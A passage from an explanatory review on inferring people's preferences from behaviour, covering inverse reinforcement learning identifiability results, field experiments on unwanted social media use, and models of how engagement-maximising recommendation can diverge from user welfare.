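The closeness of 54 to 59 also doesn't mean much, because the 0.59 is how confident a single observer should be under the model. If all 50 judges had been exactly that confident and had named the more likely preference, all of them would have said the café. The experiment does show that many people don't just count visits.

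Agreement with human judges is evidence that the model captures how people interpret each other, but it can't show that those interpretations are correct. The walkers were fictional, so they had no actual preferences to compare with the judges' answers. People can also share a mistaken theory of why others act as they do. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement and for tests in more realistic settings.

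### Explanations that no behaviour can rule out

The model supports conclusions from a few walks because it includes only certain kinds of people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without this restriction. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer knows the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if p(R) = π.

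They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy. So even an observer who knew everything a person would ever do could not rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three especially simple explanations that fit any behaviour. For Petra, who decides in the afternoon to go to bed early and then watches videos at midnight, the three possible explanations are as follows.

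| Explanation | How she decides | What she values | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Takes the action with the highest score | Whatever she actually does scores 1, everything else 0 | She is right to plan an early night and right to stay up |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest score | Whatever she actually does scores −1, everything else 0 | She is wrong to plan an early night and wrong to stay up |
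| No preferences | Behaves as she does regardless of the scores | Everything scores 0 | Nothing she does is good or bad for her |

Offering her a choice a day ahead or correcting her beliefs would not help, because her policy already includes her responses to both. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves a person's ranking unchanged, and an observer can resolve some other ambiguities by watching an optimal chooser in more environments.

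Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a person trying to help Petra does, there is some reward function under which it is at least half as bad as the worst thing they could have done. If the helper can't tell whether Petra would be better off awake or asleep, no choice is safer than tossing a coin, which gives the wrong answer half the time.

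When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits becomes a program for the policy with a little extra code that applies the planner to the reward function, so no such explanation can be much simpler than the policy. But a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become one of the explanations in the table, such as "score 1 if the action is what the policy would do". These explanations are therefore about as simple as any that fit can be.

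Simplicity also fails to distinguish the correct explanation of Petra's behaviour from one that reverses her preferences. Suppose a second account flips the sign of everything she values and has her aim for the lowest score wherever the true account has her aim for the highest. It predicts identical behaviour while giving her the opposite preferences, and the program that describes it is hardly any longer.

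These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct account of Petra is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the correct account is more complex than the three in the table. It would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Even if this argument failed, the mirror image would remain.

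Nobody seriously thinks that Petra is perfectly anti-rational, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the reason for rejecting the idea can't come from her behaviour, which fits it perfectly. They call such reasons normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. The experiments with human judges are perhaps best seen as a way to find out what those assumptions are.

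The model of Alice and Beth relies on several assumptions. Because α is never negative, nobody in the model systematically prefers worse options. The model assigns utilities to restaurants, not to individual steps, so Alice cannot have wanted her exact route for its own sake. A person with no preferences would wander at random, and so would be very unlikely to take either walk. Most people would readily accept these assumptions. The assumption that k is a bias to remove, rather than part of what Alice wants, is more controversial and raises the same dispute as β.

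How a person reaches a decision may provide some of the missing information. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a strong hand decides to stay in. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but an observer who could follow her reasoning would see whether it depended on the cards or on her opponent's manner. The observer would have to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards, and identifying those parts in a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

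### Correcting for a known bias

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future can still fail to work out what would be best for that person by inferring their rewards and removing the discounting. This can happen even when the observer has unlimited data and makes all the usual assumptions.

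In their example, buying a gym membership has a utility of −1, exercising has a utility of −16, and the benefits that follow have a utility of 30. The person can also go home before either step, which is worth 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 at the outset, so a naive person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Without discounting, the full plan would be worth 13.

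A second person might get a pleasure of 1 from buying a membership, dislike exercise by 1 and gain no later benefit from it. They would value buying at +1, because they expect to go home afterwards, and exercising at −1 once at the gym. In the model, choices depend only on the differences in value between the options available at the time. These differences are the same for both people, so they buy memberships and skip the gym equally often. Without discounting, the first person should exercise and the second should go home.

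Skalse and Abate show that such pairs exist for both naive and sophisticated people, for every reward function and in almost every setting where the sequence of choices must end. The exception is when the corrected discount function gives the next step the same weight, relative to the present, as the person does. The ambiguity therefore does little harm if an observer only wants to predict the same person in the same setting, but it matters if the observer wants to know what the person would choose without the bias.

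The proof covers only a fixed set of options, however, and adding an option can distinguish the two gym members. Before they buy anything, the observer could ask each of them to make a binding decision about whether to exercise. At that point, exercising is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2 to the first person and −1/2 to the second, so only the first would commit to exercising. Like the econometric results on β, the theorem limits what observers can learn from ordinary records, so they have a reason to collect choices made in advance.

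Biases can even make preferences easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan give an example in *Human irrationality* (2021), where a person can head for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer doesn't learn which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and goes for the reward they value more. Beth's detour is informative for a similar reason. It shows that donuts tempt her, whereas someone immune to temptation would have walked straight to the café.

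### When the model of the person is wrong

An observer who makes enough assumptions will get an answer, but some of the assumptions will be false. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the most common models treat people as optimal, or as optimal apart from some randomness, and that human behaviour is far more complicated than any of these models. The observer can't detect the mismatch from the method's output alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that when the observed behaviour doesn't come from the assumed kind of decision-maker, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own.

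*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that small errors in the assumed model of behaviour, such as a slightly wrong discount rate, can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. For example, suppose someone discounts by a factor of 0.99 per day and does something unpleasant today for a benefit in a year's time. The benefit then counts for about 2.6 per cent of its value. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.98 thinks it counts for about 0.06 per cent, and so infers that the benefit is about 41 times as large as it is.

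Checking the model's predictions does not reliably expose such errors. Suppose a student revises for 99 days and sits an exam on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys revising predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model in which she wants to pass the exam could easily do worse if it were slightly wrong about when she takes breaks. If the exam were cancelled, the first model would still predict that she carries on revising, and a system that relied on it might send her past papers she no longer needed.

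People's beliefs also change while the observer is watching. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates someone who repeatedly chooses between four options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. When the observer was wrong about how uncertain this person had been at the start, the resulting errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the person gained experience. This is reassuring for choices with quick and visible consequences, but less so for choices like Nora's.

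Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study the question more generally for people who start out choosing badly and improve, either because their average regret shrinks over time or because their choices approach those of a noisily rational person. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

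### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

An observer could try to learn biases from tasks with known goals instead of assuming particular ones. Reddy and colleagues learned people's beliefs about a machine's controls this way. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planner, using a neural network that takes a map and its rewards and predicts the person's moves.

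Shah and colleagues tested their method on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or hyperbolic discounters, either naive or sophisticated. Each kind also had a version whose choices included random noise. The network learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. The researchers scored each method by the share of the available reward that someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

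Learning the biases achieved 89.5 per cent on average, compared with 79.7 per cent for the same kind of network when it assumed that people were noisily rational and 67.0 per cent when it assumed perfect rationality. But the network planned only approximately. For people who were rational, learning the biases achieved 86.9 per cent, while an exact calculation that assumed rationality achieved 98.1 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning biases.

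Their detailed results are more favourable to learning than this suggests. The exact calculation also did well for naive discounters who chose without noise, at 96 per cent, probably because these agents still tended to reach the best square eventually. With noise added, it fell to 48 per cent, compared with 98.5 per cent for the method that had learned their biases. Real people are noisy as well as biased, so this comparison may be more relevant.

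Shah and colleagues also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. This recovered about 85 per cent of the available reward if they first trained the network to imitate a rational planner and then let it adapt. Without that starting point, one version recovered only 2.6 per cent, yet it was the best at predicting what people would do on new grids. It predicted 72 per cent of rational people's moves, compared with about 63 per cent for the versions that started from rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore arises in practice, since a network trained only to fit behaviour learned an explanation that predicted well but was useless as a guide to what people wanted.

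More recently, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoided modelling the planner by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples where both are known. On the grids that Shah and colleagues designed, the network came close to the maximum score for every kind of simulated person. The method also worked for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a target, even though the demonstrations showed only gestures towards the target. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards.

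Schwarzer and colleagues found that consistent mistakes harmed inference less than random ones. If a demonstrator always reaches for a point opposite the real target, the network can learn to reverse the error. But when different goals lead to the same behaviour, the network can only output the average of the rewards that the behaviour might reflect, even with unlimited data. If the training examples contained equal numbers of the two kinds of gym member, the average would put the burden of exercise at 8.5 and the later benefit at 15. These estimates would imply that everyone who buys a membership and goes home should have exercised, which is wrong for half of them.

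The method also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples. Shah and colleagues similarly assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, but acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who puts off tedious transcription work may have no trouble closing a video app.

For a platform, the hardest part would be obtaining the known rewards. It would first have to establish some users' considered interests in another way, for example by asking them which sessions they were glad of afterwards. Those answers would be the normative assumptions, and any error in them would carry over to everyone else. If the platform used viewing time instead, the network would learn to infer from people's behaviour that they want to watch more videos.

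## Field experiments on unwanted phone and social media use

Ordinary records occasionally contain choices that people made in advance. Customers of postal DVD services, for example, picked films days before they could watch them. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman analysed four months of such records in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009). They distinguished films that people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, from films they simply want to watch, such as action films. The same customer tended to keep "should" films longer than "want" films. Customers were also slightly more likely to return two films in the reverse of the order they had rented them if they had rented the "should" film first.

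Present bias would explain this, since people find a documentary more appealing for next week than for tonight. But they may also be waiting for a free evening to watch a demanding film, without having abandoned their plan to watch it. The difference shrank as customers gained experience with the service, perhaps because they learned about their present bias or about how much free time they had. Experimenters can better distinguish such explanations by changing the price of an activity, offering people limits and asking them to predict their own behaviour.

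### Payments, limits and predictions

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) did all three with American adults who owned Android phones. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the 1,933 people in the final sample averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps. The experiment ran from March to July 2020, with four surveys three weeks apart.

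A random quarter of participants learned that they would earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a three-week period that began three weeks later. Separately, a random 60 per cent could set daily time limits for each app, and any changes took effect the next day. Once they reached a limit, most of this group either had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes to extend it or could not extend it at all.

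The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks they used them 12 minutes a day less. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as habit formation, meaning that using the apps now increases the desire to use them later.

The limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Setting a limit was optional, but 89 per cent of those who could set one did so at some point, and 78 per cent still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks. When asked to choose between money and keeping the limits for another three weeks, people gave up $4.20 on average, although about 42 per cent would give up nothing.

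Demand for commitment can reflect confusion, as it seemed to in Carrera and colleagues' gym experiment. Allcott and colleagues argue that confusion is less likely here, because participants kept their limits for weeks and those who set tighter limits also reported a stronger wish to cut down.

After seeing their recent average in the surveys, participants also predicted their future use, and could earn $1 or $5 for accurate predictions. People with neither payments nor limits still underestimated their use in the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent.

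They were better at predicting habits. Before the payments started, people due to receive them correctly expected to use the apps less even after the payments ended. Under Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, they should have started cutting down before the payments began, because a weaker habit would make the later reduction easier. The model in *Digital Addiction* implies an early reduction of about 16 minutes a day for people who fully take habits into account. The actual reduction in the second half of the waiting period was about 2 minutes a day, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People seem to have known that the apps were habit-forming but not acted on it.

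### How the model reaches 31 per cent

To estimate how much use results from self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues assume that a person keeps using the apps until an extra hour is no longer worth its price at that moment. In the simpler version of their model, this happens when

ξ + ζs − kx + γ = p

Here x is hours of use per day and p is the price of an hour, which is normally zero. The person values use at ξ apart from habit, and habit adds ζs to that value. The parameter k measures how quickly the value of a further hour falls as use increases. The last term on the left, γ, is the temptation of the moment, which someone choosing in advance leaves out.

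The model therefore represents present bias as a fixed addition to the immediate pleasure. Its predictions are similar to those of the β–δ model, but the experiment does not estimate β.

The habit stock s depends on past use:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

where each period lasts three weeks and ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how long past use matters.

Each part of the experiment helps estimate one of these quantities. The payments made an hour of use cost $2.50, and people responded by cutting their use by 55.9 minutes, or 0.93 hours. So k is 2.50/0.93, or about 2.68. This number converts the other changes in use into dollars.

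| Observation | Minutes per day | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction from limits in the first three weeks | 24.3 | 2.68 × 24.3/60 | Temptation of $1.09 per hour |
| Underestimate of future use | 6.1 | 2.68 × 6.1/60 | Unforeseen temptation of $0.27 per hour |
| Reduction in the three weeks after payments, compared with the reduction during them | 19.2 and 55.9 | 19.2/55.9 | A minute less now leads to 0.34 minutes less in the next period |

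The first two rows imply that people failed to foresee about 25 per cent of their temptation. This is far less naivety than Augenblick and Rabin found with transcription tasks. The difference may partly reflect the method, because someone who has just read their recent average can predict their use quite well by repeating it, without understanding why they use the apps so much.

Temptation alone adds 24.3 minutes a day, and those minutes strengthen the habit, which leads to more use. Allcott and colleagues estimate ρ at about 0.3 from how quickly the effect of the payments faded. At that value, one extra minute a day eventually adds another 0.49 minutes through habit, those 0.49 minutes add 0.24, and so on. Including the first minute, the total is 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96 minutes. Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes, which is 31 per cent of the original 153 minutes.

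### What the estimate depends on

About half of the 48 minutes therefore comes from the habit calculation, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt it. If limits remove temptation and habits then weaken, the effect of the limits should grow, rising under the estimates above from 24 minutes a day to about 41 by the fourth three-week period. In the last week of that period, the effect was 19 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues point out this tension and suggest that people may have lost motivation to use the limits, which would hide the weakening of the habit. They also suggest that habits may respond differently to limits and to payments. In that case the multiplier might not apply, and the share would be closer to 16 per cent, the reduction that the limits achieved.

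The calculation also assumes that the limits removed all temptation and had no other effect. They probably left some temptation in place, because people often extended their limits when they reached them. Without extensions, the limits would have cut people's original phone use by 53 minutes a day. But some extensions may have been sensible responses to an unexpected message or a dull evening, and strict limits may have blocked use that people would have endorsed. When Allcott and colleagues estimated temptation in other ways, including from what people would pay for the limits, they got values between about $1 and $3 an hour, so $1.09 is near the bottom of the range.

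Calling the extra use unwanted also requires something like the long-run criterion, because the experiment shows only that many people choose to use less when they decide a day ahead.

People who cut back on the six apps may spend some of that time on other screen use. When the limits reduced use of these apps by 22 minutes, participants spent about 12 minutes more on other phone apps and reported using the six apps for about 4 minutes more on other devices. The payments caused no detectable shift to other phone apps, and Allcott and colleagues do not know why the limits and payments differed in this respect.

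Even if 31 per cent of use is unwanted, the harm could be fairly small. In the model, the first excess minute does almost no harm, and the last does harm at a rate of $1.09 an hour. The average over the 24.3 minutes a day that temptation directly adds is half that rate, so the loss is 24.3/60 × 1.09/2, or about $0.22 a day. Over three weeks this comes to $4.62, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits. In the policy paper *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) scale this loss up to 254 million American users and get about $20 billion a year. They compare it with estimates that individual platforms each bring Americans benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. These figures do not show how a long period of lower use would affect people's welfare, because the experiment could not identify whether a habit is in itself good or bad for someone.

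Individuals also differ widely from the average, so a platform that assumed everyone wanted 31 per cent less use would be wrong about most of its users. According to the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. At the start of the study, 42 per cent said they used their phones the right amount.

### A month without Facebook

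Researchers can take away a service entirely and ask people how they feel without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median user wanted about $100 to do so.

Deactivation freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. Their subjective well-being, measured by a survey index, rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to just above the 53rd percentile if well-being is normally distributed.

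So people demanded a substantial payment for something that made them feel slightly better. This need not be a mistake. Someone may keep using Facebook to follow the news or support a friend, even if it does nothing for their mood.

But after the month away, people who had deactivated Facebook demanded less payment to go without it than people who had not, and they continued to use it less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that traditional measures may overstate how much users benefit.

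One explanation is that people had underestimated how pleasant life without Facebook would be. Their original valuation would then be a mistake, like Google users' low opinion of Bing before they tried it, and the lower one would be better informed. Alternatively, the month away may have weakened their habit of using it, or friends may have found other ways to keep in touch. Facebook would then be worth less to them than before, and both valuations could have been correct when people gave them. People who had just coped without Facebook may also have stated a lower value to seem consistent or to please the researchers.

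Following people after they return to Facebook could help separate these explanations. If the break corrected a belief, their valuations should stay low even after they resume their old routine, but if it weakened a habit, their valuations should rise again as the habit returns.

In the experiment with phone payments, people correctly predicted that they would use the apps less after the payments ended. This favours habit over corrected beliefs as the explanation here, because people could hardly have predicted that the break would teach them something surprising. If they had already expected to enjoy the extra time, they would have had no belief to correct. Participants in the Facebook study, however, gave up the service completely and may have had more to learn.

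A much larger study found smaller effects on mood. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, report two experiments from the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. In each, one group stayed off the platform for all six weeks and a comparison group stayed off for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

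More than 35,000 people took part, and the researchers worked in partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*, the effects were roughly 15 to 22 per cent as large as those of an average psychological intervention. The experiments may understate the benefit of leaving if the comparison group's week away also had a lasting effect. The improvement seemed to come mainly from people over 35 in the Facebook experiment and from women under 25 in the Instagram one. That analysis was exploratory, so these patterns need confirmation.

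### Why people value products they would rather not exist

Economists often measure the benefit of a free service by how much people would have to be paid to give it up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers did this in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019). The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month. For search engines, which people find harder to replace, the median was over $17,000 a year, although those choices were hypothetical. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors concluded that digital goods create large gains in well-being that national income statistics don't measure.

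*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students. Both platforms provided a benefit by the standard measure, but the benefit became a loss once the researchers also counted the effects on people who do not use the platforms, such as social exclusion. An earlier version of the paper reports that "large shares of active users prefer each platform not to exist".

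A person can demand a large payment to leave a platform and still wish that it did not exist. For example, suppose Rosa's classmates arrange their social lives on an app. The table shows her welfare in dollars per month, relative to a world where the app was never invented.

| Situation | Rosa's welfare |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the app, including Rosa | −10 |
| Everyone except Rosa uses the app | −60 |
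| The app does not exist | 0 |

If only Rosa leaves the app, she goes from −10 to −60, so she will demand at least $50 to leave. But she would pay up to $10 for the app to disappear. If all her classmates feel the same way, adding up the payments they demand suggests that the app benefits each student by $50, even though it makes each of them $10 worse off.

The payment accurately measures how much Rosa loses by leaving while everyone else stays, but not what she would lose if nobody had the app. The two findings therefore don't contradict each other, although they also concern different services. Search engines, for instance, are useful to someone whose friends don't use them, so the large payments people demand for giving them up are less likely to reflect fear of exclusion.

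Unlike Petra and Mina, Rosa has neither present bias nor false beliefs. She would make the same choice a day ahead, and telling her more about the app would not change it. An observer could discover her preference only by asking about a situation she cannot bring about herself, in which everyone leaves the app together.

The deactivation studies have a similar limitation. Most of each participant's friends presumably stayed on Facebook, so participants' answers provide little evidence about what life would be like if everyone left. People would then no longer miss out on events that others organised there, but they would also lose whatever the network had provided.

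Exclusion and self-control problems can reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues (2026) point out that one person's excessive use may draw in friends, whose habits then strengthen. *Digital Addiction* does not include this effect in its estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use. If use does spread in this way, the share across a whole population could be higher.

### Paid volunteers and short periods

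Participants in these experiments were not a random sample of users. For *Digital Addiction*, 3.3 million people saw the advertisements, about 26,000 clicked and fewer than 2,000 remained in the final sample. Two-thirds had a college degree, compared with 30 per cent of American adults, and their average age was 34. The researchers also excluded people who already used another app to limit their phone use, about 5 per cent of the sample. Adjusting for demographic differences increased the estimated effect of self-control problems, but it cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a willingness to let researchers monitor one's phone.

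Deactivation studies also cannot include people who refuse the payment offered, and those people may depend on the platform most. An average gain among those who accept is therefore weak evidence that everyone would benefit from leaving.

Timing may also have affected the results. Both sets of deactivation experiments took place just before American elections, when feeds probably contained more political argument than usual. The *Digital Addiction* experiment began during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, which 88 per cent of participants said had increased their phone use. Their answers about 2019 suggest that the pandemic did not greatly change their self-control problems, although they may have misremembered how they felt a year earlier.

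In *Digital Addiction*, concentration improved over six weeks, but happiness, anxiety and depression did not measurably change. Six weeks is probably too short to reveal whether friendships weaken or whether people find something better to do. The experiments also do not show what happens with less encouragement. The surveys in *Digital Addiction* helped participants choose limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect that providing the limit-setting feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

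The evidence most strongly supports the claim that many adults use social media more than they would choose to a day ahead, and that easy-to-use limits help some of them cut down. It doesn't support applying the 31 per cent figure to other countries, children or current platforms. The six apps did not include TikTok, and short videos have become much more common since 2020. Allcott and colleagues found similar effects among participants under 30, but their data include nobody under 18, the age group at the centre of much of the policy debate.

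## Why more engagement can mean less benefit

In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a party guest eats a whole bowl of crisps without really deciding to. Her host concludes that she loves crisps and refills the bowl. She eats that too and goes home wishing she hadn't. The host means well but assumes that what the guest eats shows what she wants. If the bowl had contained salad, the same assumption would probably have done no harm.

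The phone experiments estimated how much people use apps against their own plans, but a platform also needs to know which of its design changes add to that use. A 2024 model by Kleinberg and colleagues in *Management Science* shows why this is difficult. In the model, a platform wants its users to be as well off as possible but observes only how long their sessions last.

### One user, two decision-makers

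Suppose Omar scrolls through a feed one item at a time. In the model, two decision-makers control what he does. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item he has just seen. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead, and decides whether he opens the app at all. The outcome depends on four numbers.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value | Average benefit to system 2 of an item it still wants |
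| q | Span | Probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another |
| p | Moreishness | Probability that an item makes system 1 continue to the next one, whatever system 2 wants |
| W | Outside option | Benefit Omar would get from spending the time on something else |

While system 2 still wants more, Omar keeps watching whether or not system 1 is interested. After each item, he has had enough with probability 1 − q, so this part of the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. He gains v from each item and gives up W to watch it, so the wanted items are worth (v − W)/(1 − q) in total.

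Once he has had enough, he can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The last wanted item leads to an unwanted one with probability p, that one leads to another with probability p, and so on. The expected number of unwanted items is therefore p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). Each of them costs him W and brings him nothing. Adding the two parts together gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

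expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility would be negative, Omar stays away, and both quantities are zero.

With W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, he wants 5 items on average, and these are worth 10 to him. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

| Moreishness | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
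| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

If p rises above 10/11, or about 0.91, a visit would leave Omar worse off, so he quits. If a platform gradually increased p, his sessions would triple in length and then stop completely. Judged by session lengths alone, the service would seem popular until it suddenly lost a loyal user, although each increase in p had made it worse for him. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. As long as a visit still gives the user positive utility, the platform can lengthen it by raising p a little more.

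### The same session length with different benefits

Sessions also get longer when content improves. Suppose p stays at 0 but Omar remains interested longer, with q = 13/14. His sessions then last 14 items on average, as they did when p was 0.9. But he wants all 14, so a session is worth 14 × 2 = 28 instead of 1.

A platform with the full distribution of session lengths could distinguish these two cases if it trusted the model completely. When p is 0, about 7 per cent of sessions end after a single item, compared with 2 per cent when p is 0.9 and q is 0.8. But the platform still couldn't tell which number is p and which is q. The wanted and unwanted parts of a session follow the same kind of probability distribution, so swapping p and q leaves the distribution of total length unchanged. Swapping them here, so that p is 0.8 and q is 0.9, raises the average value of a session from 1 to 16.

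Content that appeals to system 1 can also be more enjoyable for system 2, so reducing moreishness is not always an improvement. Suppose each item's value is 3 + p, with q and W as before. Omar's utility is highest when p is about 0.55. His sessions then last 6.2 items and are worth 11.5, compared with 10 for content with no moreishness. As p rises further, his sessions get longer but are worth less. They are longest when p is about 0.94, at nearly 20 items worth nothing in total.

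A platform that experimented with small changes would be right to treat longer sessions as a sign of improvement on the way from 0 to 0.55, but it could not tell from those experiments when to stop.

### What content a platform can choose

A platform sets p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing features it can measure, such as the topic or length of a video. Each choice produces some combination of the three numbers, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can reach its content manifold. They compare manifolds to kinds of food. Salads vary in how nutritious they are and sweets in how unhealthy they are, but improving a salad is a different task from improving a sweet. Unlike a restaurant, which knows what is in its food, a platform does not observe the benefit that users get from its content.

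Mixing several kinds of content is one way to create a manifold. If each item comes at random from one of several sources, the feed behaves like a single source with the weighted average of their p, q and v. Suppose a platform has celebrity gossip with p = 0.9 and science videos with p = 0, and both have q = 0.8 and v = 3. Gossip alone gives Omar a utility of 1, and science alone gives him 10. An even mixture has p = 0.45 and gives him 9.2, with only 0.8 unwanted items on average. The mixture is worth nearly as much as science alone because the science videos give system 2 regular chances to stop. A platform that maximised session length would show him only gossip, since sessions would last 14 items on average, compared with 5.8 for the mixture.

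Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content on a manifold is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value, or both. If the most engaging content is no more moreish, its sessions can't contain more unwanted items, so the extra length must come from items the user wants. More wanted items can be worth less in total only if each is worth less.

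The second possibility requires no weakness of will. Suppose Omar wants to fix a tap. One good video, worth 6 to him, would tell him everything, so he would watch it, gain 6 − 1 = 5 and leave. A padded series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.875 would keep him for 8 items and give him only 8 × (1.5 − 1) = 4. He would willingly watch every part because he still needs the information, and a lock on the app would only make it harder to finish the job. Moreishness is zero in both cases, so a platform that looked only for compulsive use would miss this problem.

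The theorem allows some increases in moreishness to be harmless, as the example with a value of 3 + p shows. A platform can use the theorem to work out what to look for when engagement and utility diverge.

Maximising engagement does little harm if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value. Let m be the highest moreishness on the manifold, and suppose every value lies within e of some number v₀. If T is the length of the session that would be best for the user, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

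2eT + m(v₀ + e)/(1 − m)

For example, with v₀ = 3, e = 0.1, m = 0.05 and T = 5, the loss is at most 1 + 0.16, or about 1.2, from a session worth about 10. The first term grows with session length, because the user can lose a little on every item. The second term grows rapidly with moreishness (m). At m = 0.9 it is about 28, more than the whole session is worth, so the theorem no longer gives a useful guarantee.

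Some services may come close to meeting these conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views might simply be the best one, whereas clickbait can attract many views despite having little value. But the conditions concern moreishness and value, so a platform needs evidence other than engagement before relying on them.

In Omar's case, pursuing his benefit would lose the platform most of its engagement, because content with no moreishness produces sessions of 5 items when the platform could have had 15. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) uses a different model and finds that maximising engagement alone can greatly reduce users' utility, while a policy that takes utility into account loses little engagement if the platform gives enough weight to the future. The reported losses range from 10.6 per cent to 0.011 per cent. The amount of engagement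 lost therefore depends on how users respond over time, and the basic version of Omar's model includes only a single visit.

### What users' answers add

Platforms can also ask people how worthwhile a session was. Survey answers are much scarcer than records of behaviour, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check whether engagement is a trustworthy measure, not necessarily to rank content directly. If design changes that lengthen sessions also tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on session length.

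Suppose Omar rates each session on the existing service, and his rating equals the utility he got from it. The table shows his average rating by session length, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Items in the session | Average utility if p = 0.5 | Average utility if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 3.7 |
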